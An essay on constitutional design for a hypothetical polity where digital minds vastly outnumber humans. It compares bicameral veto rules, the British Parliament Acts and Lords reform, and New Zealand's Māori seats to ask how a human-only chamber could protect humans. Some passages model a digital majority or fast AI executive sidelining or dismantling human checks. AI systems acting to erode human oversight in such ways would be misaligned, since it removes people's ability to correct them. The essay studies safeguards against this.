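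Extra seats in one of two chambers don't guarantee a group extra money. *Bargaining in Bicameral Legislatures* (Snyder, Ansolabehere and Ting, 2003) models a lower house whose districts have equal populations and a Senate where every state has the same number of seats, whatever its population. If the lower house writes the spending bill and the Senate can only accept or reject it, every lower-house district can expect the same amount, and small states gain nothing from their extra senators. They can gain when the Senate starts bills or needs a supermajority to pass them, or when the spending comes in large indivisible projects. Humans might therefore do better with a modest number of seats in a chamber that can propose budgets than with many seats in a chamber that only votes on them.

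### What courts have allowed

In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled that seats in both houses of a state legislature must be apportioned by population. The case concerned Alabama, where some state senators represented about 41 times as many people as others. Alabama could not defend its plan by pointing to the US Senate, because the original states had been sovereign before they formed the union and Alabama's counties never had been. *The Senate*, an article in the *Journal of Law & Politics*, notes that courts have repeatedly told states that they may not copy Congress's scheme. On the same day as *Reynolds*, the Court struck down an unequal plan in Colorado even though a majority of voters had approved it in a referendum.

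Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was more lenient in its Lisbon judgment of 2009, which concerned the treaty containing the limits of 6 and 96 seats. The court noted that a vote in the smallest member country could count about twelve times as much as a German one. It accepted this because the EU was an association of sovereign states, and its citizens also had a say through their own parliaments and governments. The court said that if the EU became a federal state, its parliament would have to meet the stricter standard of equality that applies within a state.

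Both courts tolerated unequal votes where separate states had joined together. In the example polity, humans and digital minds would live in one state, and no digital mind would have a country of its own. Humans could argue that they resemble the founding states because they had a constitution before any digital mind could vote, but a court might not accept the analogy. In a country with a constitutional right to equal votes, a court could therefore strike down an ordinary law that created human seats. This is a strong reason to put the seats in the constitution, as the United States did with its Senate.

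The European Parliament's *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024) proposes a way to combine degressive seats with equal votes. Countries would keep their unequal allocations, and parties would receive extra seats so that each party's total matched its share of the EU-wide vote. This could work in a legislature where humans and digital minds supported the same parties. If every human voted for a human party, however, the extra seats would cancel the guarantee. If humans were 1 per cent of voters, the assembly would need 10,000 members for their 100 seats to match their share of the vote.

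## What powers a human-only chamber would hold

Humans hold every seat in a human-only chamber, however many digital voters there are. The chamber's powers over bills determine what it can do for them. Suppose the example polity keeps its 300-seat first house, elected in proportion to population, and adds a human-only chamber of 100 members. With 990 million digital voters, humans hold 3 seats in the first house.

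If the first house votes 297 to 3 for a bill that lets data centres draw cooling water ahead of farms and towns, and the human chamber then rejects it 100 to 0, the deadlock rule determines what happens next. This rule is the procedure for settling disagreements between the two houses.

| Deadlock rule | Real example | Fate of the water bill |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto | United States: neither house can overrule the other | It fails |
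| Suspensive veto | Britain: under the Parliament Acts, the Lords can delay most bills for about a year | It becomes law after the delay |
| Repeated exchange of amendments | France: the bill shuttles between the houses | It depends on how the exchange ends |
| Joint sitting | India and Australia: the two houses vote as one | It passes by 297 votes to 103 |
| Final vote by the first house | Spain: an absolute majority of the lower house can override the Senate at once | It passes with 297 votes |

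In France, a bill goes back and forth between the houses until they agree or a stopping rule ends the exchange (Tsebelis and Money, *Bicameral Negotiations*, 1995). Without a stopping rule, the human chamber could return the water bill forever, which would give it an absolute veto. But the French government can stop the exchange by convening a committee of seven members from each house. If the committee fails, the government can ask the lower house to decide alone after one more reading in each house. Under the French rule, a human chamber could try to persuade the other house but could not veto the bill.

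### The joint sitting

Article 108 of India's constitution lets the president call a joint sitting of both houses when they reach a final disagreement on an ordinary bill, or when one house has held it for more than six months. According to the Parliament of India, the bill then needs a majority of the members present and voting. Sansad TV's *Article 108 of the Constitution provides for joint sitting of both houses* lists only three such sittings, in 1961, 1978 and 2002. NDTV reports that the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, defeated an anti-terrorism bill by 113 votes to 98 on 21 March 2002, and that a joint sitting passed it by 425 to 296 five days later.

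In the example polity, a joint sitting has 400 members, 297 digital and 103 human. If each group votes together, the humans lose every vote, and the human chamber would need 294 members to force a tie.

Requiring three-quarters of the joint sitting would narrowly restore the veto. The water bill would need 300 votes, 3 more than the digital members have. If the first house then grew by 12 seats and digital candidates won them all, they would have 309 of 412 votes, which is exactly three-quarters and enough to pass the bill. A rule that enlarged the first house as the population grew could add those seats without any vote.

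India may soon change the balance between its houses of parliament. In 2026 the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, approved a package of bills that would enlarge the lower house from 543 seats to 815, as reported in Business Standard's *Rajya Sabha passes the Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour*. At least half the state legislatures must still ratify the change. The Rajya Sabha would stay at 245 members, so its share of a joint sitting would fall from about 31 per cent to 23 per cent, according to Outlook India's *Rajya Sabha Role in Delimitation Bills*. The Rajya Sabha could have blocked the package, because constitutional amendments need a special majority in each house and can't go to a joint sitting, but its members voted for it by 177 to 65.

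Australia's constitution prevents this kind of dilution by requiring the lower house to have, as nearly as practicable, twice as many members as the Senate. The same ratio would give the example polity a first house of 200 members, but digital members would still win a joint sitting by 198 votes to 102.

A joint sitting is also much harder for an Australian government to get. Under section 57 of the constitution, if the Senate rejects a bill, the House of Representatives must wait three months and pass it again. After a second rejection, the Governor-General may dissolve both houses and call elections for every seat. The two houses may sit together only if the new House passes the bill and the new Senate rejects it, and the bill then needs a majority of all members of both houses, including those absent. The Australian Senate's *Disagreement between the Houses* counts seven of these double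 dissolutions, only one of which, in 1974, led to a joint sitting.

Governments that called elections this way in 1914 and 1983 lost, and the risk of losing gives a government a reason to compromise first. A united digital majority would face almost no such risk, since human voters elect only 3 members of the first house.

### Why a veto favours existing law

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as any person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The "winset" of the status quo is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to it, and only these policies can replace it. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, and the winset also shrinks as the players' preferences move apart. Adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others has no effect. A human chamber would therefore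 matter only when it disagreed with the first house.

Tsebelis takes no general view on whether stability is good, because that depends on whether one likes the existing law. Humans would probably like much of it at first, having written it before digital minds could vote, but a law's effects can change even if the law stays the same.

Suppose the law pays every human $1,000 a month. The human chamber would like $1,300, the digital majority in the first house would like $400, and each side prefers amounts closer to its own. The stipend stays at $1,000 because the human chamber rejects any cut and the first house rejects any increase. But if prices rise by 5 per cent a year, after ten years $1,000 buys only what $614 bought at the start. The human chamber cannot veto this loss of more than a third of the stipend's value, because it happens without a bill.

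After about nineteen years the stipend is worth slightly less than $400 in original dollars, so both sides want to raise it. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* describes the standard model of this situation, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978. One side makes a proposal, and the other can only accept it or keep the status quo. The digital majority would offer the equivalent of $400, its preferred amount, and humans would accept because the current stipend is worth less.

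A stipend that needs new funding every year is even less secure, because payment stops by default if the first house leaves it out of the budget. The human chamber could pass a bill to restore the stipend, but the first house would reject it. Australia's deadlock procedure would not help, because it covers only bills that begin in the lower house, according to Parliament of Australia's *Section 57 of the Constitution*.

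Drafters can reduce the problem by linking the stipend to prices and keeping last year's funding in force by default until both houses agree on a change. The choice of price index would matter a great deal, because one weighted by the combined spending of humans and digital minds might mostly track the price of computing, which could fall while food became more expensive. A veto still couldn't make an agency send out payments. If ministers left the payment office without staff, humans might not receive the money they were legally entitled to.

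### What delay is worth

A power to delay is most useful against an opponent in a hurry. In Tsebelis and Money's theory, impatience to reach agreement drives bargaining between two houses, and the side that can wait longer tends to get better terms. Their evidence for the role of impatience is fairly thin, because *The process of intercameral bargaining* (Tsebelis and Money, 2009) examines six laws that the French legislature passed between 1971 and 1981.

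Digital minds that ran a hundred times as fast as human brains might experience a one-year delay as a century. If so, they might concede a lot to avoid it, and even a short suspensive veto would be valuable to humans. The delay would also give humans a year to organise opposition or prepare a legal challenge.

But during a one-year delay, fast minds could do a century's worth of planning, while human members would have only a year to study the bill. Fast minds might not be impatient either, since a digital mind could pause itself until the delay was over, and one with no natural lifespan might lose little by waiting. Some projects would take years anyway, because pipes and power stations still have to be built, and delaying those by a year would set fast minds back much less than their thinking speed suggests.

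Delay can also hurt humans when they are the ones who need to act. *Rapid fire governance*, a blog essay about AI in the US government, warns that if an executive uses fast AI, a month's delay in stopping it could allow the equivalent of years of subversion. The essay offers an argument rather than evidence, but the same concern applies to a human chamber. Delay protects humans only if the disputed action has to wait, and it favours ministers if they can start diverting the water while the houses argue.

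A fast first house could also overwhelm the chamber with work. If the first house passed 10,000 bills a year, each of the 100 human members would have to handle about two a week. Many would go through unread if silence counted as consent. Australia's High Court dealt with a smaller version of this problem in 1975, when it held that the Senate must have a reasonable time to consider a bill. It struck down a law from the 1974 joint sitting because the government had started counting the required three-month wait too early. A human chamber would need similar protection, with "reasonable time" based on how fast humans can read.

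### Governing around the chamber

Even an absolute veto over bills leaves a government other ways to act. Many constitutions give the second chamber less power over budgets. In India, money bills deal only with matters such as tax and spending. The Rajya Sabha, the upper house, has just 14 days to recommend changes to them, and the lower house may reject its recommendations. A government can exploit this by putting other policies into a money bill. In 2016 India's government passed the law behind Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, as a money bill, and the lower house rejected the changes the Rajya Sabha proposed.

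Emergency measures can take effect before either house votes on them. India's government may issue an ordinance, a temporary decree with the force of law, when parliament isn't in session. According to Frontline's *The POTA passage*, the measures that went to joint sittings in 1978 and 2002 were already in force as ordinances when the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, rejected them. An ordinance lapses six weeks after parliament returns, but both houses must vote to end it sooner. A human-only chamber with the Rajya Sabha's powers could not cancel an emergency water decree on its own.

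Most governments also make detailed rules under powers that a legislature has already delegated. If the human chamber had approved a law letting ministers set water quotas, it would have no vote on later changes unless the law required one. Blocking bills may even increase officials' power. Tsebelis argues that when a political system can't produce change, judges or bureaucrats may make law themselves. If the human chamber vetoed every water bill, it could leave water policy to an agency that humans don't control.

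A human chamber with a vote on appointments could refuse hostile candidates to head those agencies. In India, only the lower house can bring down the government. Under a similar rule, a digital majority in the lower house would choose the ministers, who might then choose the heads of the police, the statistics office and the agency that pays the human stipend. The human chamber would also need a rule against leaving temporary appointees in office indefinitely, or a government could avoid the chamber's vote by never nominating anyone.

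A government can also change the form of a measure to avoid a veto. When President François Mitterrand of France refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing government, its majority in parliament passed the measures as ordinary laws instead, which he couldn't veto. The human chamber's powers would therefore have to depend on what a measure does rather than its form.

### A veto over everything, or over a list

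One way to close these gaps is to require the human chamber's consent to every law, budget, decree and senior appointment. The obvious drawback is deadlock. Bräuninger and König (1999) describe how Helmut Kohl's government in West Germany could not reform outdated rules on tax, employment, education and health in the years before unification, when rising public debt and falling foreign investment suggested that reform was needed. They also cite a more favourable view, that Germany's two-house system is slow but effective in the long run.

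A broad veto also invites extortion. Suppose digital minds urgently need a law on hardware safety that humans don't object to. The human chamber could still refuse to pass it without a higher stipend. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) analyses this tactic. When the proposer doesn't know what the veto holder would accept, the veto holder has an incentive to reject offers it prefers to the status quo, in the hope of getting better ones.

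Bargaining is the main way a veto could win humans anything new. Its success would depend on the human members keeping secret the least they would accept. If digital minds could predict exactly what that was, they would offer no more.

Joseph Carruthers, a delegate to the convention that drafted Australia's constitution, argued in 1897 for a deadlock procedure because a 99 per cent majority that can't change the law legally may do so illegally. He wanted a constitution that would "bend and not break". Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that in 21 advanced democracies between 1955 and 2015, institutions with restrictive vetoes were more likely to be lawfully weakened or abolished, unless their political make-up consistently matched that of the body they checked. A human-only chamber's make-up would differ from the first house's by design, so it would probably face similar pressure to be weakened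 or abolished.

The usual reply is to limit the absolute veto to listed subjects. Second chambers already vary in this way. Testa's *Bicameralism* describes a range from houses with equal powers to houses restricted in what they can do and on which matters. The human chamber's list might include the stipend, food and water supplies, and the chamber's own powers. It would also have to include the deadlock rule and the size of the first house, since a change to either could destroy the veto. On everything else, the chamber could have a suspensive veto or none. Digital minds could then pass their hardware law without human consent, but humans could no longer trade that consent for a higher stipend.

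Such a list is hard to keep within its limits, as Germany's experience shows. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, has an absolute veto only over certain kinds of bills, and the lower house can override it on the rest. For decades about half of all federal laws needed the Bundesrat's consent, because a single clause setting out how the states must administer a law could make the whole bill subject to the veto. Governments responded by splitting bills. In 2000 the governing parties divided their plans for same-sex partnerships into two bills so that the main one would not need the Bundesrat's consent, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the resulting law in 2002.

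A human chamber would face similar disputes, because almost any bill about electricity or land affects food and water somewhere. A court would have to decide which bills the list covered, so humans would need a say in choosing the court's judges.

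## How Britain's elected house stripped the hereditary Lords of power

Until 1911 the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament, could reject almost any bill for good. Most of its members were hereditary peers, men who had inherited their seats with a title. Nobody elected them, and an ordinary law could change their powers because Britain had no written constitution to prevent it. Parliament removed the Lords' absolute veto in 1911, then removed the hereditary peers in two stages, in 1999 and 2026. A human-only chamber would also base membership largely on birth, so the methods that worked against the peers might work against it.

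### The rejected budget

By long-standing convention, the Lords did not change or block measures on tax and spending. The convention was not law, as the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* points out. In 1909 the Lords broke it by blocking the Liberal government's "People's Budget", which taxed high incomes and land to pay for pensions and warships.

The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, called an election for January 1910. His Liberal Party lost its majority but stayed in office with the support of Irish nationalist and Labour members, and the Lords let the budget through in April. By then the dispute had shifted to the Lords' veto, which the Irish members wanted to end because the Lords had used it in 1893 to stop a bill for Irish self-government. A second election, in December 1910, left the parties almost level again. The Liberals had not won a decisive victory, but they could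 say that they had gone to the voters twice and that the peers were unelected.

### The threat to pack the chamber

The government still needed the Lords to pass the bill that would limit their veto, so it relied on the monarch's power to create new peers on the prime minister's advice. No law limits how many the monarch can create. Asquith obtained a private promise from King George V before the December election. In an August 1911 debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Creation of Peers*, an opposition speaker complained that the Crown had accepted the advice at least eight months before anyone needed to act on it.

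The Journal of Liberal History's *The House of Lords pass the Parliament Bill* puts the King's promise at over 200 new peers, while PoliticsHome reports that Lord Crewe, the Liberal leader in the Lords, spread word of 300 to 400. Officials planned to introduce six new peers an hour, so introducing 300 would have taken 50 hours.

The Conservative peers would now lose the veto whichever way they voted. If they let the bill pass, they would keep their majority in the Lords and the power to delay bills. If they rejected it, the new peers would pass it anyway, then stay on and vote for every later Liberal bill. One faction, the Hedgers, wanted to give way, while another, the Ditchers, wanted to resist to the end. During the final debate the minister Lord Morley said that if the bill fell, the government would create enough peers to prevent a second defeat, as the Hawke's Bay Tribune (1911) reported.

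On 10 August 1911 the Lords passed the bill by 131 votes to 114. According to PoliticsHome, the majority consisted of 81 Liberals, 37 Conservatives and 13 bishops. If the 37 Conservatives had stayed away, the bill would have failed by 94 votes to 114. The threat to create new peers worked by dividing the government's opponents, and the King never had to carry it out. In his diary that night, quoted in Hardie's *The King and the Constitutional Crisis of 1911*, he was relieved to escape "any further humiliation by a creation of peers".

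The same threat could defeat a human-only chamber. Suppose the chamber has 100 members and the government may appoint more. The government would need 101 new members to pass a bill that all 100 oppose, but only 21 if they split 60 to 40 against it. Requiring every member to be human would not help much, because a digital government could surely find 101 sympathetic people among 10 million. The chamber would need a fixed number of members, elected only by humans.

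Britain still has no limit on the size of the Lords, though Lord Burns, a former senior civil servant, proposed one in a 2017 review. Llewelyn reports in *Labour must honour its manifesto and replace House of Lords* that Burns was disappointed in October 2026 by how little interest successive prime ministers had shown.

### What the 1911 Act left

The *Parliament Act 1911* replaced the Lords' general veto with powers that depended on the kind of bill. The table includes the change Parliament made in 1949.

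| Kind of bill | Lords' power from 1911 | Lords' power since 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Money bill | One month's delay | One month's delay |
| Most other public bills | About two years' delay, over three sessions | About one year's delay, over two sessions |
| Bill to prolong a parliament beyond five years | Absolute veto | Absolute veto |
| Bill that starts in the Lords | Absolute veto | Absolute veto |

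The Speaker, who presides over the Commons, decides which bills count as money bills, meaning those that deal only with tax, spending and similar matters. The Act forbids any court to question this decision, which determines how long the Lords may delay a bill. If a human-only chamber were subject to the same rule, an officer of the digital majority's house could classify a cut in the human stipend as a money bill and leave the chamber a month to object.

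The veto on prolonging a parliament protects voters by stopping a Commons majority from postponing elections indefinitely. The Act contained no similar exception to protect peers from bills that changed the Lords' powers or membership, and later governments made use of this omission.

### Using the procedure to widen itself

Labour won the 1945 election and began to nationalise major industries. The Lords did not reject the government's early bills, but ministers expected them to resist the nationalisation of iron and steel. The Lords could delay a bill by two years, so a bill they rejected in the fourth year of a parliament could not become law before the next election. In 1947 the Commons therefore passed a bill to cut the delay to one year.

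Party leaders tried to negotiate how long the Lords could delay a bill. According to the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005), the Conservatives insisted on at least twelve months from a bill's third reading, its final stage in the Commons. Labour offered nine months from that stage or a year from the second reading, the main early vote, whichever was longer. The two sides were only three months apart, but Labour wanted the delay to give the Commons time to reconsider, while the Conservatives wanted it to give the public time to form an opinion. If a human-only chamber could delay bills but not block them, its drafters would face the same choice, since persuading millions of human and digital voters takes longer than asking members to vote again.

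The talks failed, and the Lords rejected the bill in June 1948. The 1911 procedure required the Commons to pass a bill in three successive sessions, so the government held an extra session that lasted only from 14 September to 25 October 1948. It still had to wait two years after the Commons first gave the bill a second reading, on 11 November 1947, and the final third reading there took place on 14 November 1949. The Lords rejected the bill again, and it became law without their consent that December. A constitution for a shared legislature would do better to measure delay in calendar time than in sessions, which a government can call whenever it likes.

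Several constitutional lawyers doubted that the 1949 Act was valid. They argued that Parliament had delegated a limited power to the Commons and the monarch in 1911, and that a delegate cannot enlarge its own authority. Others replied that the 1911 Act had created a second way of making full Acts of Parliament. In 1911 some peers had tried to prevent further cuts to their powers by adding a clause that required special wording in every Act passed without the Lords. But the clause did not forbid amending the procedure, and the 1949 Act updated the wording.

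The question reached the courts after Parliament banned hunting with dogs in 2004 under the shortened procedure. Supporters of hunting argued that the 1949 Act was invalid, so the ban was too. Britain's highest court was then a committee of judges within the House of Lords, and in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005) the judges rejected the challenge. They reasoned that the 1911 Act had restricted the Lords rather than delegated power to the Commons, according to Knowledge's encyclopedia article *Parliament Act 1911*. The Court of Appeal had also ruled against the hunters, finding that the debates of 1911 showed a common understanding that the procedure could be used to shorten its own delay, according to the summary in *Regina on the Application of Jackson and others v HM Attorney General*.

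The judges disagreed about the one veto that the 1911 Act had expressly kept for the Lords, which covered bills to prolong a parliament. Most of them resisted the conclusion that the Commons could use the Act's procedure once to delete this exception and again to postpone an election. *The definition of Parliament after Jackson*, an academic article, argues that the logic of their decision supported that conclusion and that they did not fully explain why they didn't accept it.

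A human-only chamber with an absolute veto over listed subjects could lose that veto in the same two steps unless the veto also covered changes to the list. The first house could remove the stipend from the list after a delay, then cut the stipend. In 2000 Lord Donaldson, a former senior judge, proposed a bill to close this gap for the Lords. The bill, which never became law, would have confirmed the 1949 Act but barred any further use of the procedure to change the Lords' powers or constitution.

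### Seven Acts and an unwritten promise

Since 1911, only seven Acts other than money bills have become law without the Lords' consent. In 1914, one provided for Irish self-government and another ended the Church of England's official status in Wales. The third was the Parliament Act 1949. The other four concerned war crimes (1991), European elections (1999), sexual offences (2000) and hunting (2004).

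The small number understates the procedure's effect. Three other times, a government reintroduced a bill in a second session with the procedure in mind, and the Lords agreed to the bill. The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) adds that peers often back down in the first session because they know the Commons can eventually pass the bill alone. Nobody can reliably count how often this has happened.

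The Lords also limit themselves through the Salisbury convention, which dates from 1945, when Conservative peers vastly outnumbered Labour ones. According to UK Parliament, the Lords do not vote down a government bill promised in the governing party's election manifesto. The convention has no legal force, but breaking it would give a government a popular reason to cut the Lords' powers again.

A similar convention would be dangerous for humans in the example polity. If a party won the votes of 990 million digital minds on a promise to end the human stipend, the human-only chamber would have to let the bill pass. An elected human-only chamber might refuse, since its members could have promised their own voters to save the stipend.

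### From inherited seats to appointed ones

Parliament began to change the Lords' membership in 1958, when it let governments appoint life peers in significant numbers. A life peer sits for life but cannot pass the title to an heir. Governments could now add members year by year without a confrontation like the one in 1911, and life peers eventually became the main alternative to hereditary ones.

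In 1999 a Labour government removed over 600 hereditary peers from the House of Lords, according to the UK Government's *Hereditary Peers Bill passes in House of Lords*. Another 92 kept their seats under a compromise that eased the bill's passage through the Lords. When one of the 92 died or retired, another hereditary peer took the seat through a by-election in which often only a handful of hereditary members could vote. New Law Journal's *Hereditary peers era finally comes to an end* repeats a description from parliament of by-elections with "twice as many candidates as voters".

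In September 2024, a later Labour government introduced a bill to end this exception. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* received royal assent on 18 March 2026 and took effect when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April. Its main section is a single instruction to omit the section of the 1999 Act that had kept the 92 seats.

To get the bill through, the government offered additional life peerages to the Conservative opposition and the Crossbenchers, who belong to no party. The opposition could choose its own nominees, subject to propriety checks. The table, based on figures from the House of Lords Library, shows who held hereditary seats on 10 March 2026, when the bill completed its final stages, and how many of them received life peerages.

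| Group | Hereditary members | Life peerages |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44 | 15 |
| Crossbench | 31 | 10 |
| Labour | 4 | 2 |
| Liberal Democrat | 4 | 2 |
| Non-affiliated | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 29 |

Three of the 29 life peerages came in December 2025 and the other 26 in May 2026. Of the 56 members who did not receive one, four retired and one died before the Act took effect, and the other 51 lost their seats.

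The hereditary peers got much less from the second bargain than from the first. The 1999 deal preserved a set of seats that new hereditary peers could fill indefinitely, while the life peerages of 2026 preserve only the places of 29 people, whose heirs will not replace them. This difference matters for humans negotiating a guarantee of seats, because a generous-sounding promise that every current human member may stay for life could leave the chamber with no humans within a few decades.

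A rule that applies equally to everyone can still change a chamber's makeup. In July 2026 a Lords committee proposed phasing in a retirement age of 80. UK Parliament's *Peers* (September 2026) shows that a flat limit of 80 in July 2029 would affect 250 of the current members, not counting bishops, almost five times as many as the 51 hereditary peers who lost their seats and got nothing in return. If a digital majority imposed the same age limit on both houses of a shared legislature, the limit might remove only humans for decades, because no digital member would yet be 80.

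### A more assertive house after 1999

Removing most hereditary peers in 1999 strengthened the Lords in some ways. Those peers had given the Conservatives a large built-in advantage, and no party has held a majority in the house since. The remaining members could also say they did not owe their seats to ancestry, which made it easier for them to challenge governments of either party.

The Acts passed without the Lords' consent only weakly support this view. Three of the seven date from 1999 to 2004, but one of them, the Act on European elections, became law before the hereditary peers left. The fate of a more recent bill supports it more clearly. In 2025 the Commons approved a bill to legalise assisted dying by a majority of 23, but it ran out of time in the Lords in April 2026 after peers tabled more than 1,200 amendments. Seven peers tabled or sponsored over 800 of them, according to LBC's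 *Over 100 peers say Lords 'failed' on assisted dying*.

Supporters of the assisted dying bill hoped to use the Parliament Act at the second attempt, which required the Commons to pass the bill again. Boston 25 News' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) reports that the Commons rejected an almost identical version by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026. The delay had given members time to change their minds, although no one can be sure that the Lords' resistance caused them to. The bill was also unusually easy to oppose, because the government was neutral and had not promised it in a manifesto.

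Peers were more cautious in December 2026 over a government bill about the legacy of the Troubles, the decades of conflict in Northern Ireland. This bill did fulfil a manifesto promise. A Conservative peer, Lord Caine, proposed an amendment requiring a public consultation before the bill could go further. The delay might have made the bill miss its deadline of 29 April 2027. Head Topics' *UK Government Averts Crisis as Lords Drop Northern Ireland Legacy Bill Challenge* reports that the Conservatives withdrew the amendment after ministers accepted a Liberal Democrat motion expressing regret about parts of the bill. The bill passed its second reading.

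These cases suggest that a chamber can gain confidence and influence after losing its veto, especially when its members have a better claim to their seats. But the House of Lords, though more assertive, could not save the last hereditary seats.

### How closely humans resemble the peers

In 1911 the hereditary peers were a small elite, and many were defending their own wealth, whereas the human voters in the example polity would number 10 million and include people who depended on the stipend for food. Peers who lost their seats kept the protection of ordinary law and could vote for members of the Commons. Humans who lost their chamber would still have votes, but they would elect hardly any members of the first house.

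Some of the case against the peers would still apply to humans. When the government announced the 2026 Act, it objected to seats "reserved for those who were born into certain families". A digital voter could make much the same objection to seats reserved for those born human. Humans would need to show, as the peers never convincingly did, that they had distinct needs that the first house was likely to neglect.

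An elected human-only chamber would have a defence that the Lords lacked, because its members could answer the charge that they represented nobody but themselves. The Institute for Government explains the Parliament Acts by the principle that the Commons, as the elected house, should ultimately get its way. That principle would not settle a dispute between two elected houses. If a digital government threatened the chamber's veto, human members could resign and stand again on a promise to defend it. The peers could not do this in 1910, when only the Commons faced elections. However, a government with 990 million voters behind it would probably reply that the chamber represented too few people to block a law, and elections would not answer that objection.

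The peers also had little power left to defend themselves. After 1949 they could delay most bills for only about a year, and they used that power to obtain 92 seats in 1999 and some life peerages in 2026. A human-only chamber that gave up its absolute veto in return for a promise of permanent seats would have little power to enforce the promise.

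## Seats elected by a separate roll: New Zealand's Māori electorates

New Zealand has reserved seats in Parliament for Māori, its indigenous people, since 1867. An ordinary law could abolish these seats, as ordinary laws abolished the hereditary peers' seats in Britain, yet there are now seven in a Parliament of 130. Only voters on a separate roll, which is open only to Māori, can elect the members who fill them. Candidates have not had to be Māori since 1967, so the guarantee now depends entirely on who can vote.

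### Four seats for 60,000 people

According to official statistics, New Zealand had about 56,400 Māori and 31,300 Europeans in 1853. By 1867 immigration had raised the number of settlers to roughly 250,000, while there were about 60,000 Māori, whose share of the population had fallen from 64 per cent to 19 per cent. Digital minds could outnumber humans in a similar way, through copying instead of immigration.

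Before 1867, few Māori could vote for Parliament because voters had to hold property and most Māori land was owned communally. The government's law officers ruled in 1859 that communal ownership did not qualify anyone to vote (Christoffel 2018, *Māori Representation in a Shrunken Parliament*). The Maori Representation Act 1867 gave nearly all Māori men over 21 a vote, twelve years before settler men had a similar right, but it created only four seats for them. By population, Māori would have been entitled to 14 or 15 seats in a Parliament of 72, according to the newsletter history *Māori Representation in Parliament Since 1868*.

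The government was at war with several Māori tribes, and supporters of the Act hoped it would reduce future conflict. Some also wanted to reward the tribes that had fought on the government's side. The number of seats had more to do with rivalry between settlers. Te Ara's *Parliament established* explains that the South Island's population had surged and its settlers had gained seats, so northern politicians proposed four Māori seats, three of them in the north, to restore the balance. Southern members would not accept more than three in the north. Rival digital factions could likewise choose the number of human seats for its effect on the balance between them.

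### When the guarantee became a ceiling

Parliament meant the seats to last five years, by which time it expected many Māori to have individual titles to their land and to vote alongside settlers. It extended them in 1872 and made them permanent in 1876. That year 395 Māori had petitioned for permanent seats and for as many members per head as Europeans had, but Parliament did not grant them the extra members. In 1885 the minister for Māori affairs, John Ballance, promised to support proportional numbers, but a year later he told a Māori meeting that Parliament would not add any members.

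The number of Māori electorates stayed at four until 1996. From 1896 to 1967, only people of mixed Māori and European parentage could stand in both kinds of seat, so this number also limited how many Māori could sit in Parliament. James Carroll, whose father was European, held European seats from 1893 until he lost in 1919. No other Māori candidate won one until 1975.

At times, however, four seats gave Māori at least their share by population. Christoffel shows that in 1887 there were 10,492 Māori for each Māori seat and 6,630 Europeans for each European seat, a gap of 58 per cent. Parliament then cut the European seats from 91 to 70 to save money. The government had wanted to abolish a Māori seat too, but dropped the plan after the Māori members and others objected. The gap fell to 17 per cent by 1890 and disappeared by 1896. Between 1908 and 1931, European seats had up to 18 per cent more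 people than Māori seats. A large gap in the Europeans' favour reopened only in 1943, when the Māori population was growing quickly. The early figures are rough because officials used inconsistent methods to estimate Māori numbers.

A fixed number of seats therefore protects a group whose share of the population is shrinking but underrepresents one whose share is growing. Humans in the example polity could be underrepresented early on. If only 5 million digital minds had the vote, humans would be two-thirds of the electorate, and a rule confining them to 100 of the 300 seats would give them half their proportional share. The constitution could avoid this by giving humans either 100 seats or their proportional share, whichever is larger. The guarantee would then give humans extra seats only once there were more than 20 million digital voters.

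### Choosing a roll

Every part of New Zealand lies in both a general electorate and a Māori one. Voters who declare Māori descent may join either the Māori roll or the general roll, and they vote in the matching electorate. Since March 2023 they have been able to switch rolls at almost any time, except in the three months before an election.

The number of Māori seats depends on these choices. Under the *Electoral Act 1993*, the South Island always has 16 general electorates. Officials divide its general electoral population by 16 to get a quota, then divide the whole country's Māori electoral population by that quota and round to the nearest whole number. The Māori electoral population includes a share of children and unregistered adults as well as people on the Māori roll. The table uses figures from Stats NZ's *Government Statistician's report for the Representation Commission 2024* (2024),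 which set the number of seats for the 2026 election.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Island quota | 1,120,593 ÷ 16 | 70,037 |
| Number of Māori seats | 520,569 ÷ 70,037 | 7.43, rounded to 7 |
| People per Māori seat | 520,569 ÷ 7 | 74,367 |

An eighth seat would have required about 4,700 more people, less than 1 per cent of the Māori electoral population. RNZ's *Highest Māori electorate turnout since MMP began* (2026) reports that the Māori roll has since grown by more than 40,000 voters, to 331,576, or 55 per cent of all enrolled Māori. Rawiri Waititi, co-leader of Te Pāti Māori (the Māori Party), argues that the roll already justifies an eighth seat. But a bill before Parliament would keep the present boundaries until the 2032 election. If the majority can postpone the next count, even a generous formula is of little use to a growing group.

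The formula has no minimum either, and the Act provides for the number of Māori seats to fall to one, or to none if too few people choose the Māori roll. In the example polity, a similar formula would give humans 30 seats at first and 3 later, the same as ordinary proportional allocation. A separate roll determines only who elects the human members, so a constitution would still have to fix their number.

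Linking the number of seats to enrolment also gives opponents a reason to influence which roll people join. Since December 2025, the Electoral Act has expressly treated it as bribery to pay someone to choose one roll over the other, and as undue influence to threaten them into it. If the number of human seats depended on enrolment, a digital majority could offer humans money to leave the human roll, and poorer humans might accept. Fixing the number of seats would remove this incentive.

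### Why a Royal Commission wanted to end the seats

Members of Parliament were already pointing out a drawback of separate rolls in the early 1900s. Frederick Pirani argued that European members took too little interest in Māori matters because their own voters were not Māori. Carroll, who was Māori, wanted everyone on one roll. Hone Heke, who held a Māori seat, replied in 1902 that Māori needed their own members because their interests were often entirely different from those of Europeans.

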